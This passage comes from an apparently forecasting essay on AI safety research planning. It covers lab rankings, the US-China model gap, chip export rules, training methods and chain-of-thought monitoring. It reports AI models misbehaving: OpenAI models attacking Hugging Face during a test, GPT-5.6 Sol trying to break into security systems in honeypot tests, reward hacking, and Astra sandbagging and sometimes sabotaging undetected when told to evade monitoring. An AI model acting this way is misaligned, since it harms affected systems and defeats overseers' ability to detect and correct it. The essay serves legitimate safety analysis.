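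Three places over seven years make 21 company-years, and the table shows between one and three replacements, depending on those choices, or 5% to 14% a year. If that rate holds, a given company has a 73% to 91% chance of still being in the group after two years and a 25% to 65% chance after nine. The chance that all three are still there after two years is 40% to 75%, assuming the companies' fates are independent. Although these figures are rough and based on very few events, they suggest that it is reasonable to plan two years of work around one of the three companies, but not nine.

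The order within the group is much less stable. Google overtook Anthropic for first place on Artificial Analysis's index overnight in October. The order by revenue also changed, though more slowly. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to about 62% by August 2026. Combined revenue had grown quickly every year since 2023, so a forecaster could have predicted most of its growth by extending the trend, but would have had little warning of how large Anthropic's share would be.

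Commentators don't agree on who is ahead now. On 26 November 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Their best public models were level on Epoch AI's index of capability, and the companies were worth about the same, although Anthropic had more revenue and had committed to buying more computing power. Eight days later, Pejic named Anthropic and Google as the two leaders. He considered who could pay for the next few years of training, and thought OpenAI's losses would make it hard to raise enough money, while Google could draw on its other businesses.

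Parekh and Pejic could both be right, because Parekh compared the companies' present positions and Pejic forecast their finances. Pejic didn't give a probability or a date by which OpenAI would drop out. Parekh's comparison is probably the better guide for an adviser choosing where to work in 2027, because a company with models as good as anyone's will matter next year even if it is losing money. Pejic's forecast deserves more weight for someone planning to spend five years inside one company.

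A safety technique that works on models from all three companies avoids most of this uncertainty, because it would still be useful if Pejic were right about OpenAI, or if Google fell behind instead. It might take longer to develop than one built for a single company's models, and the companies may not give outsiders equal access. People who have to choose one employer can't spread the risk this way, but they can favour skills and contacts that would help them move to another.

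## Which countries: Chinese developers and the chip rules

All three leading developers are American companies, so someone who can move between them still depends on the United States staying ahead of China. Forecasters have treated this as a safe assumption a few years ahead but not decades ahead. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Campos was 85% confident that China is more likely to lead if AGI comes after 2030 than if it comes sooner. This is another comparison, so it would be true even if China's chance of leading rose only from 2% to 4%.

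In a back-of-the-envelope calculation attached to their Forethought note of January 2026, MacAskill and Taylor estimated each country's chances if AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill put the chance that the United States, rather than China, wins the race to AGI at 95%, 80% and 50% for the three dates. Taylor estimated the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. She gave the United States 85%, 55% and 35%, and China 10%, 30% and 50%. On her estimates, if one of the two gains that advantage, the chance that it is the United States is 89%, 65% and 41%, so she is more pessimistic than MacAskill about the American lead at every date.

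Events up to December 2026 can provide some evidence about the 2027 figures but much less about the other two, except by showing how quickly the gap can change.

### Measuring the gap

The gap between Chinese and American models is usually measured in months. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag followed the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American.

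That estimate stops before the Chinese releases of 2026. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in early 2026. It can stand in for the gap between the countries because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

The four-month estimate of China's lag uses a more lenient method than the seven-month estimate, so comparing the two doesn't show that the lag shrank. The more lenient method counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the estimate rises to six months. Epoch AI's open-weight estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so on that comparison the gap grew slightly in early 2026.

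The lag is also hard to measure because developers release models in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but the first American model to reach 150 was OpenAI's GPT-5, more than eight months before K2.6. Either gap could be called the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's releases and compare the lines.

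The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does roughly this. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. This choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates, since Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

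CAISI's method also shows why a gap in percentage points can mislead. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

It then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success on any task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If DeepSeek's model solves an easier task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 43 percentage points to less than five. The two models did tie at 96% on one mathematics contest, but on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%.

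A small percentage gap is therefore weak evidence unless the tests are hard. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The analysts attributed the change to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which had reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. The fall from May to June is better evidence than the size of the gap, because both figures come from the same source, but one strong model in one field produced much of the fall.

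Lags also differ by skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI found that this lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months |
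| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Clark, quoting AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| ChinaTechNews, quoting Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance of Chinese and American models | June 2026 | 6% |

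The gap between American and Chinese developers is by far the largest in computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in one year as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent more still. Unlike benchmarks, which measure what a country's developers have already done, computing power measures what the country could do next. If AI systems take over AI research, how many of them a developer can run will depend on its chips, so China could fall behind even with models nearly as good as America's.

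### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before answering. Investors were startled that a company with so little computing power had come so close to OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks later. It scored only about two points higher than R1 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about eight times as much computation. The comparison covers only training runs, so it leaves out any computation DeepSeek used for experiments.

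In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, though the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing power. The paper was right about computing power but wrong about models, at least on Epoch AI's index. As of December 2025, no Chinese model on the index had beaten OpenAI's o3, which was released in April.

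Moonshot caused the next shock on 16 July 2026 by releasing Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion adjustable weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6–12 months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the gap could narrow to weeks. The AI newsletter Interconnects more cautiously suggested that it had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

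Later evidence favours the cautious view. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested its cyber skills together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws, on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 and the best American models to step 28.5.

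Someone who changed plans in July because of claims that China had "erased" the lead would have been reacting mainly to coding rankings. By December, Moonshot had a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it still scored 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

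The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale rentals. The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

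That is far fewer than the million or more chips that each of the three leading developers uses. But if each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them could repeat the computation in R1's training in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of early-2025 quality abroad without a licence, though not one that competes with the leaders' models.

The chip rule's early effects are hard to separate from those of OpenAI and Anthropic blocking distillation from their models. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said these blocks had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and it expected the time between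 its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is no further behind on release than the last. Suppose American progress is steady and a developer releases a model every six months, each three months behind on release. The lag grows to nine months before the next release brings it back to three, so it averages six. With a year between releases, the lag grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. Other Chinese developers would offset some of this increase by releasing models in between.

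Reports in late November, including Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also said that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. The figure comes from DeepSeek researchers, who reportedly estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation completely. The estimate is about distillation, not chips, and American companies haven't achieved a complete cut-off. A nine-month lag would be within the range that Epoch AI recorded before 2026.

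### How much of China's progress depends on America

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

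The scale of distillation is certainly large. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that distillation can undercut chip controls, because it lets a developer draw on abilities that an American rival has already paid to create. But nobody has shown how much worse Chinese models would be without it. Kimi K3's uneven results could mean that its makers copied some skills and not others, as The Decoder suggested, or that they simply cared more about coding than about cyber attacks.

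Chinese developers achieved at least some of their efficiency themselves. A company with few chips has a strong reason to get more from each one, and export controls may have strengthened this incentive. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size. Competitive Chinese models have appeared despite the controls, though no one can know how good they would have been with unlimited chips.

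The division matters most to people who want American companies to slow down. If American models stopped improving and Chinese developers carried on at their present speed, a seven-month lag would disappear in seven months. If the Chinese developers moved at half speed without new American models to learn from, the lag would take 14 months to disappear. The present lag is the same in both cases, so tilmanr and Schaeffer want people to ask how large the gap would be during a slowdown.

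Over a longer period, the main uncertainty is how well China can make its own chips. The export rules work because the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain. If the rules push China into building a strong chip industry, as Ord suggested in his Forethought essay, rules that protect the American lead in 2027 might help to end it by 2035. MacAskill and Taylor add that if AI takes longer to arrive, rapid growth is more likely to come from producing huge numbers of chips, and that China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly.

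A policy adviser's view of export controls should therefore depend on when they expect transformative AI. If they think it will probably arrive before 2029, the short-run delay matters more. If their median is 2038, like Ord's, they also need to estimate how much the controls speed up China's development of its own chip industry, since Chinese leaders might have wanted one anyway.

### Choosing whom to work with

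As of December 2026, MacAskill's 95% for the end of 2027 looks reasonable. To catch up by then, Chinese developers would have to make about 17 months' worth of American progress in 13 months if they are four months behind now, or 21 months' worth if they are eight months behind. They would also have less computing power and, if the new measures work, less access to American models. Unreleased American models may be further ahead still.

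The leading country has so far been easier to predict than the leading company, since the lead passed overnight in October from one American company to another. The size of the gap between countries is much harder to predict, and serious estimates made in 2026 ranged from weeks to eight months.

These forecasts allow a rough comparison of safety work in the two countries. Suppose a project helps only if it reaches developers in whichever country wins, and would help equally in either. The table shows how many times as effective a year of work in China would have to be to match a year in the United States. It treats Taylor's chances of dominance as chances of winning.

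| AI does all AI research by the end of | MacAskill, US : China | Effectiveness needed | Taylor, US : China | Effectiveness needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95 : 5 | 19 times | 85 : 10 | 8.5 times |
| 2035 | 80 : 20 | 4 times | 55 : 30 | 1.8 times |
| 2045 | 50 : 50 | Equal | 35 : 50 | 0.7 times |

Work in China could be several times as effective per person if very few people do it, by the reasoning about neglect that Cotton-Barratt used in 2015. A factor of 19 is hard to believe for 2027, though. MacAskill and Taylor point out that the present AI safety community has close ties to the leading American companies and would have less influence if development moved to China. A newcomer would probably spend most of the year before the end of 2027 getting to know people.

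For 2035, the required factor is low enough that the neglect of this work might be enough to provide it. A community of Chinese safety researchers that could matter by then may need most of the intervening years to grow, which is a reason to begin soon. MacAskill and Taylor warn that postponing work meant for long timelines sometimes has drawbacks. A funder with a broad forecast might reasonably pay for such a community now, even if an individual with good contacts at Anthropic should stay in San Francisco.

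This comparison assumes that the danger comes from whoever is first, which isn't true of misuse. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests anyway. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. But AISI said the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

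A Chinese developer that is always six months behind can therefore still determine when a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. Persuading Moonshot to test for such abilities before it publishes a model's weights could be valuable even if AI research is automated in 2027 and China never takes the lead. The value would depend on Moonshot continuing to publish its best models, which is a separate forecast. Without having to persuade anyone, people who defend computer systems can treat an ability in a closed American model as a warning that an open-weight model will probably have it within about four to eight months.

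China also matters in the short run to anyone planning a slowdown, even if they are confident that an American company will be first. Karnofsky's plan for Magma needed a delay of six to 24 months. If the American companies agreed to wait for one another, they could delay for roughly as long as Chinese developers lag behind them, and several of the 2026 estimates of that lag are below six months. A year-long slowdown would need Chinese participation, or evidence that Chinese progress would also slow once American models stopped improving.

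## Which training methods: what reasoning models changed and what they left alone

A safety technique that works on models from all three leading developers still depends on how those developers train them. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, considered what people could usefully do before anyone knew how advanced AI would work. He proposed preparing for "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that can do what humans do but is built with known techniques, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that AGI would be built this way at more than 10%, and thought prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

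Known techniques might have turned out to be a dead end, but Christiano gave reasons to prepare for them anyway. Researchers could begin immediately because they had real systems to experiment on. Much of what they learned would probably carry over, since even a new kind of AI was likely to use many of the same techniques. AI was also most likely to be built from known techniques if it came soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because of diminishing returns. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's argument from neglect.

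Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing which form AI will take. If the most likely form has probability *q*, someone who prepares for it has a chance *q* of doing useful work. Knowing the right form in advance would raise that chance to 1 and so multiply the expected value of her work by at most 1/*q*. If *q* is 0.25, she loses at most a factor of four. Ord had guessed in 2014 that specific research done decades early might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. A loss that large means either that no form had even a 10% chance or that later researchers have other advantages, such as better tools. The limit applies only to expected value, so a researcher who prepares for a form with a 25% chance will still have prepared for the wrong one three times in four, although a large group can divide its members among the most likely forms.

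Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main centre for the theory of idealised agents, thought that nobody could make prosaic AI safe without understanding intelligence much more deeply. One objection was that a system trained to behave in a certain way will mostly do so, but with odd exceptions, which may matter more when people use such systems to build stronger ones. Christiano replied that there was only weak evidence that making prosaic AI safe was impossible. He added that if it was impossible, people needed to find out early, because they would then have to agree not to build it.

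MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* also took seriously the possibility that AGI might have a lot in common with the machine learning of the day. The research agenda by Taylor et al. (2016) required any solution to work on systems much more capable than existing ones. This ruled out solutions that relied on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

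Ten years later, Christiano's bet on the general kind of AI system looks good. As he expected, the leading models are neural networks that developers train with large amounts of computing power, partly by reinforcement learning. But the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, appeared seven months after he wrote, so nobody in 2016 could have fitted their work to it.

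### How long each part of the method has lasted

Gradient descent is the most basic part of the training method. Software measures the error in a network's output, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Researchers were training networks with several layers this way in the 1980s. The method became the dominant approach to AI after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

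Transformers that predict text are more recent. OpenAI trained its first GPT model, which is one of these, in 2018. These transformers pass each fragment of text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds information from the fragments before it.

The later stages of training change fastest. Training on human feedback reached the general public with ChatGPT in 2022, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks followed with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. By mid-2025, xAI had reportedly used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. Developers have mostly added new stages without dropping old ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safety work during both the pretraining and the reinforcement learning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

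We can use a crude rule to turn these ages into forecasts. If we look at a method at a random moment in its life, and it has already lasted *a* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*).

| Part of the method | Dominant or in wide use since | Chance of two more years | Chance of nine more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and gradient descent | 2012 | 88% | 61% |
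| Transformers that predict text | 2018 | 80% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with long reasoning | 2024 | 50% | 18% |

The rule ignores what people know about the methods, and the starting dates are debatable. The 50% estimate is probably too low, since all the leading developers have invested heavily in this kind of training and none has announced a replacement. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. By this rule, text-predicting transformers are about as likely to survive two years as one of the three leading companies is to stay in the leading group.

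### What changed with o1

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why this wasn't enough for hard problems. A model can do only a limited amount of work in a single step of computation, so it has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, as a person does with a long sum. Earlier models would write out this chain of thought if a user asked, but o1's developers trained o1 to do this well.

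Suppose a model being trained this way attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, and a checker finds that four of the answers are right. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the software compares each attempt's score with the average. It makes every step in the four successes more probable, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and every step in the twelve failures slightly less probable, because they scored 0.25 below it. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need many problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

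Developers can train a reasoning model by rewarding only its final answer. They can also score each step, or have the model search through many possible continuations. According to a comparison in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 used neither addition, while AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, used both. A safety researcher who knew only that reasoning models were coming couldn't have known which version of this training to study.

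The other half of the change was inference scaling, which means using more computing power to answer each question. OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the amount used per question. Both charts showed computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again.

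People inside OpenAI knew about the new method long before outsiders did. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, more than a year before o1. He recalls spending that night at the office trying to absorb that he would see machines smarter than people in his lifetime. Outsiders could foresee the general direction, as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario shows, but someone who started a two-year project in 2023 would have been more than halfway through when the method became public.

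### Rules that count training computation

The change also affected governments. Regulators wanted to single out the few most capable models without burdening everyone else, and they used training computation as a convenient proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act placed extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

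In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published in February 2025, Ord argued that inference scaling could break this approach. His rule of thumb was that multiplying the computation behind each answer by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its pretraining by five:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

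A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train is well below both thresholds. By this rule, using about 27 times its usual computation per answer would let it match a model at the EU threshold, and using about 720 times would let it match one at the American threshold. In Ord's example, a model with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations.

Running every query at 10,000 times the usual cost would ruin a company with millions of users, but it would be more affordable for somebody who needed only a few answers. In the October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) adds that inference scaling might therefore increase some kinds of misuse, such as seeking help with biological weapons. Most of the other changes soften the argument. In February Ord wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but in October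 he wrote that inference scaling would "complicate" it. He also noted that gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that the most capable models would probably still take a great deal of computation to train.

Regulators have only partly adapted to reasoning models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The law California passed that autumn, a year after o1, still used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, along with a company revenue test. But the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to account for inference when they assess risks. The EU's AI Office can also bring a model under the stricter rules based on its capabilities, which Ord says California's law doesn't allow.

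Thresholds also had a weakness unrelated to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they stay fixed while the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier would be one-sixteenth of the frontier level in two years and would cover many more models. Regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain also rely on developers to report their own figures.

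Ord's essay is a useful example of planning for a change of method, because he separated two cases. If developers mainly spent the extra computation on answering users' questions, he expected less need for giant data centres and a smaller role for open-weight models. If they spent it on making better training data, pretraining could start growing again. He said developers would probably do both. By 2026 companies were building larger data centres than ever, and Kimi K3 had made open-weight models a bigger political issue, so anyone who had treated the first case as a forecast would have prepared badly.

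### Safety research that carried over

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano among them, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which clip was better. They trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. If it gives clip A the score *r*(A) and clip B the score *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

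1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip, which would have been hard to describe in code.

The procedure needs only a network that learns by gradient descent and people who can tell which of two results is better, so OpenAI could later move it from robots and game-playing agents to the written answers of language models. Reasoning models have reduced its share of training, because an automatic checker, where one exists, costs less than paying people to judge. Developers still use human judgements for matters such as tone or harm, which no simple checker can score.

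In 2017, DeepMind researchers also built a set of toy worlds on small grids of squares to test whether reinforcement-learning agents behaved safely. In one world, the agent could disable a switch that might interrupt it. Another tested whether the agent broke the rules when no supervisor was present. These agents started with no knowledge, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about supervisors and off switches before anyone tests it. Results about which learning algorithm passed in a grid are therefore little help in predicting how a language model will behave.

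The questions behind the toy worlds have lasted much better. After OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built honeypots, tests with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of tests that told it to develop attacks, while Astra never did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had likewise listed five practical problems before large language models existed. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Training on checkable tasks has made this problem more important, because a model can learn to fool the checker.

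These examples suggest that research lasts when it concerns a problem many systems share or relies only on the oldest parts of the training method. But they are a few cases chosen with hindsight, and even a problem stated well in 2016 needed new tests ten years later.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The written reasoning of models such as o1 gave safety researchers a new way to look for signs of planned misbehaviour, because a person or another model can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring this reasoning could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues) called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,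 including Pachocki, co-wrote the paper.

Reading the models' reasoning proved useful within a year. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports that it was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught the attack if the system had been running.

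Monitoring depends partly on models being unable to hide their reasoning, so it fails the test that Taylor and colleagues set in 2016. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still presented this inability as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke fewer safety rules overall than its predecessor. But the company concluded that it needed ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning.

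Many people blamed Astra's design. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes text through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. A 100-layer model that runs 20 of its layers four times performs 160 layers of computation for each fragment of text it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives other developers a strong reason to copy the design. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the reports were true, this "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring would probably get harder for reasons unrelated to design.

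Later evidence mostly supports Pachocki's second point. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the trend to ordinary progress as well as to some design changes. One measure of progress in pretraining is perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A model that gives the true fragment a probability of one in eight on average has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) found the same pattern in evidence from several sources. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra without written reasoning can probably complete half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40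 minutes, although the possible range is eight minutes to an hour.

A safety technique can therefore lose its value while the training method it was built for stays in use. Developers could weaken monitoring just by getting better at text prediction and reinforcement learning, so a researcher can't use a forecast that transformers will last until 2028 to predict whether her monitor will still work then.

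The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's answer. It helped on all three kinds of model that the researchers had made harder to monitor, though nobody has yet shown that it would work on Astra. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models but still wrote legible and informative reasoning.

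Outsiders can't easily follow the trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposed five things for developers to report, including whether the reasoning is readable, whether it reflects what the model computed, and how much it helps a monitor. None of the three leading developers reports all five, though each is reported by at least one of them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI's customers could see only summaries of its models' reasoning. An outside researcher who wants to improve monitoring would therefore need special access, and that access would also have to last until the project ends.

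Two years passed between o1 and Astra. Research on reading o1's reasoning was a good choice for someone worried about those two years, though it would have looked like a poor use of time to someone who expected transformative AI in 2035. The research helped to explain a serious incident in 2026, and OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning whenever customers let it use tools.

### Whether the present recipe is enough

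In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, assumed that existing methods would produce AI that could replace a top AI researcher by 2027. These methods were large pretraining runs, software that lets models act as agents, and extensive further training. He had once thought there was about a 30% chance that models would fail to make good use of extra computation per answer, but o1 and its successor o3 convinced him that this probably wouldn't be an obstacle. He still expected some engineering problems, such as with memory, but no fundamental ones.

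The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence, partly because errors accumulate. If each fragment a model writes has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 1,000 fragments will be sound 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 almost never. Reasoning models have weakened this argument because they often correct their own mistakes, so a single error needn't ruin the answer. Their success at mathematics and programming doesn't answer another of his objections, that text contains too little information about the physical world and that machines need to learn by predicting what will happen in it.

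Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in 2025 that AI trained on human data would be limited by what humans know. They expected the next generation of agents to learn mostly from their own experience over long periods, with rewards that come from the world. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is already a step in this direction, so the change could be gradual, with no clear point at which the old method ended. If MacAskill and Taylor are right that models are easier to align because they learn about human values from human text, that safety advantage could shrink as experience replaces text.

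Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models will fall short of AGI and that somebody will eventually find a learning algorithm more like the brain's, which might need far less computing power. If it did, compute thresholds would miss the most dangerous systems, export controls on chips would do little, and the companies with the most chips might lose their advantage. The forecasts about companies and countries therefore depend partly on the forecast about methods.

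Results from 2026 favour Hobbhahn over LeCun on how far the recipe can go. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and of generalising to new ones, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Astra reportedly adds a new kind of internal loop to the recipe, but it is still a transformer with pretraining and reinforcement learning. Byrnes's view is harder to test because he expects language models to be useful and still lack something essential, so each better score is only weak evidence against it. Sutton's lab is too new for its results to be evidence for or against his view.

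A complete successor is a small risk to plans that run to 2028, because a leading developer would have to adopt a new method that someone had discovered and scaled up, all within about two years. OpenAI took more than a year to go from convincing results to a released product with o1, which only added a new stage to existing models. All three proposed successors deserve weight in plans that run to 2035.

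### When AI does the research

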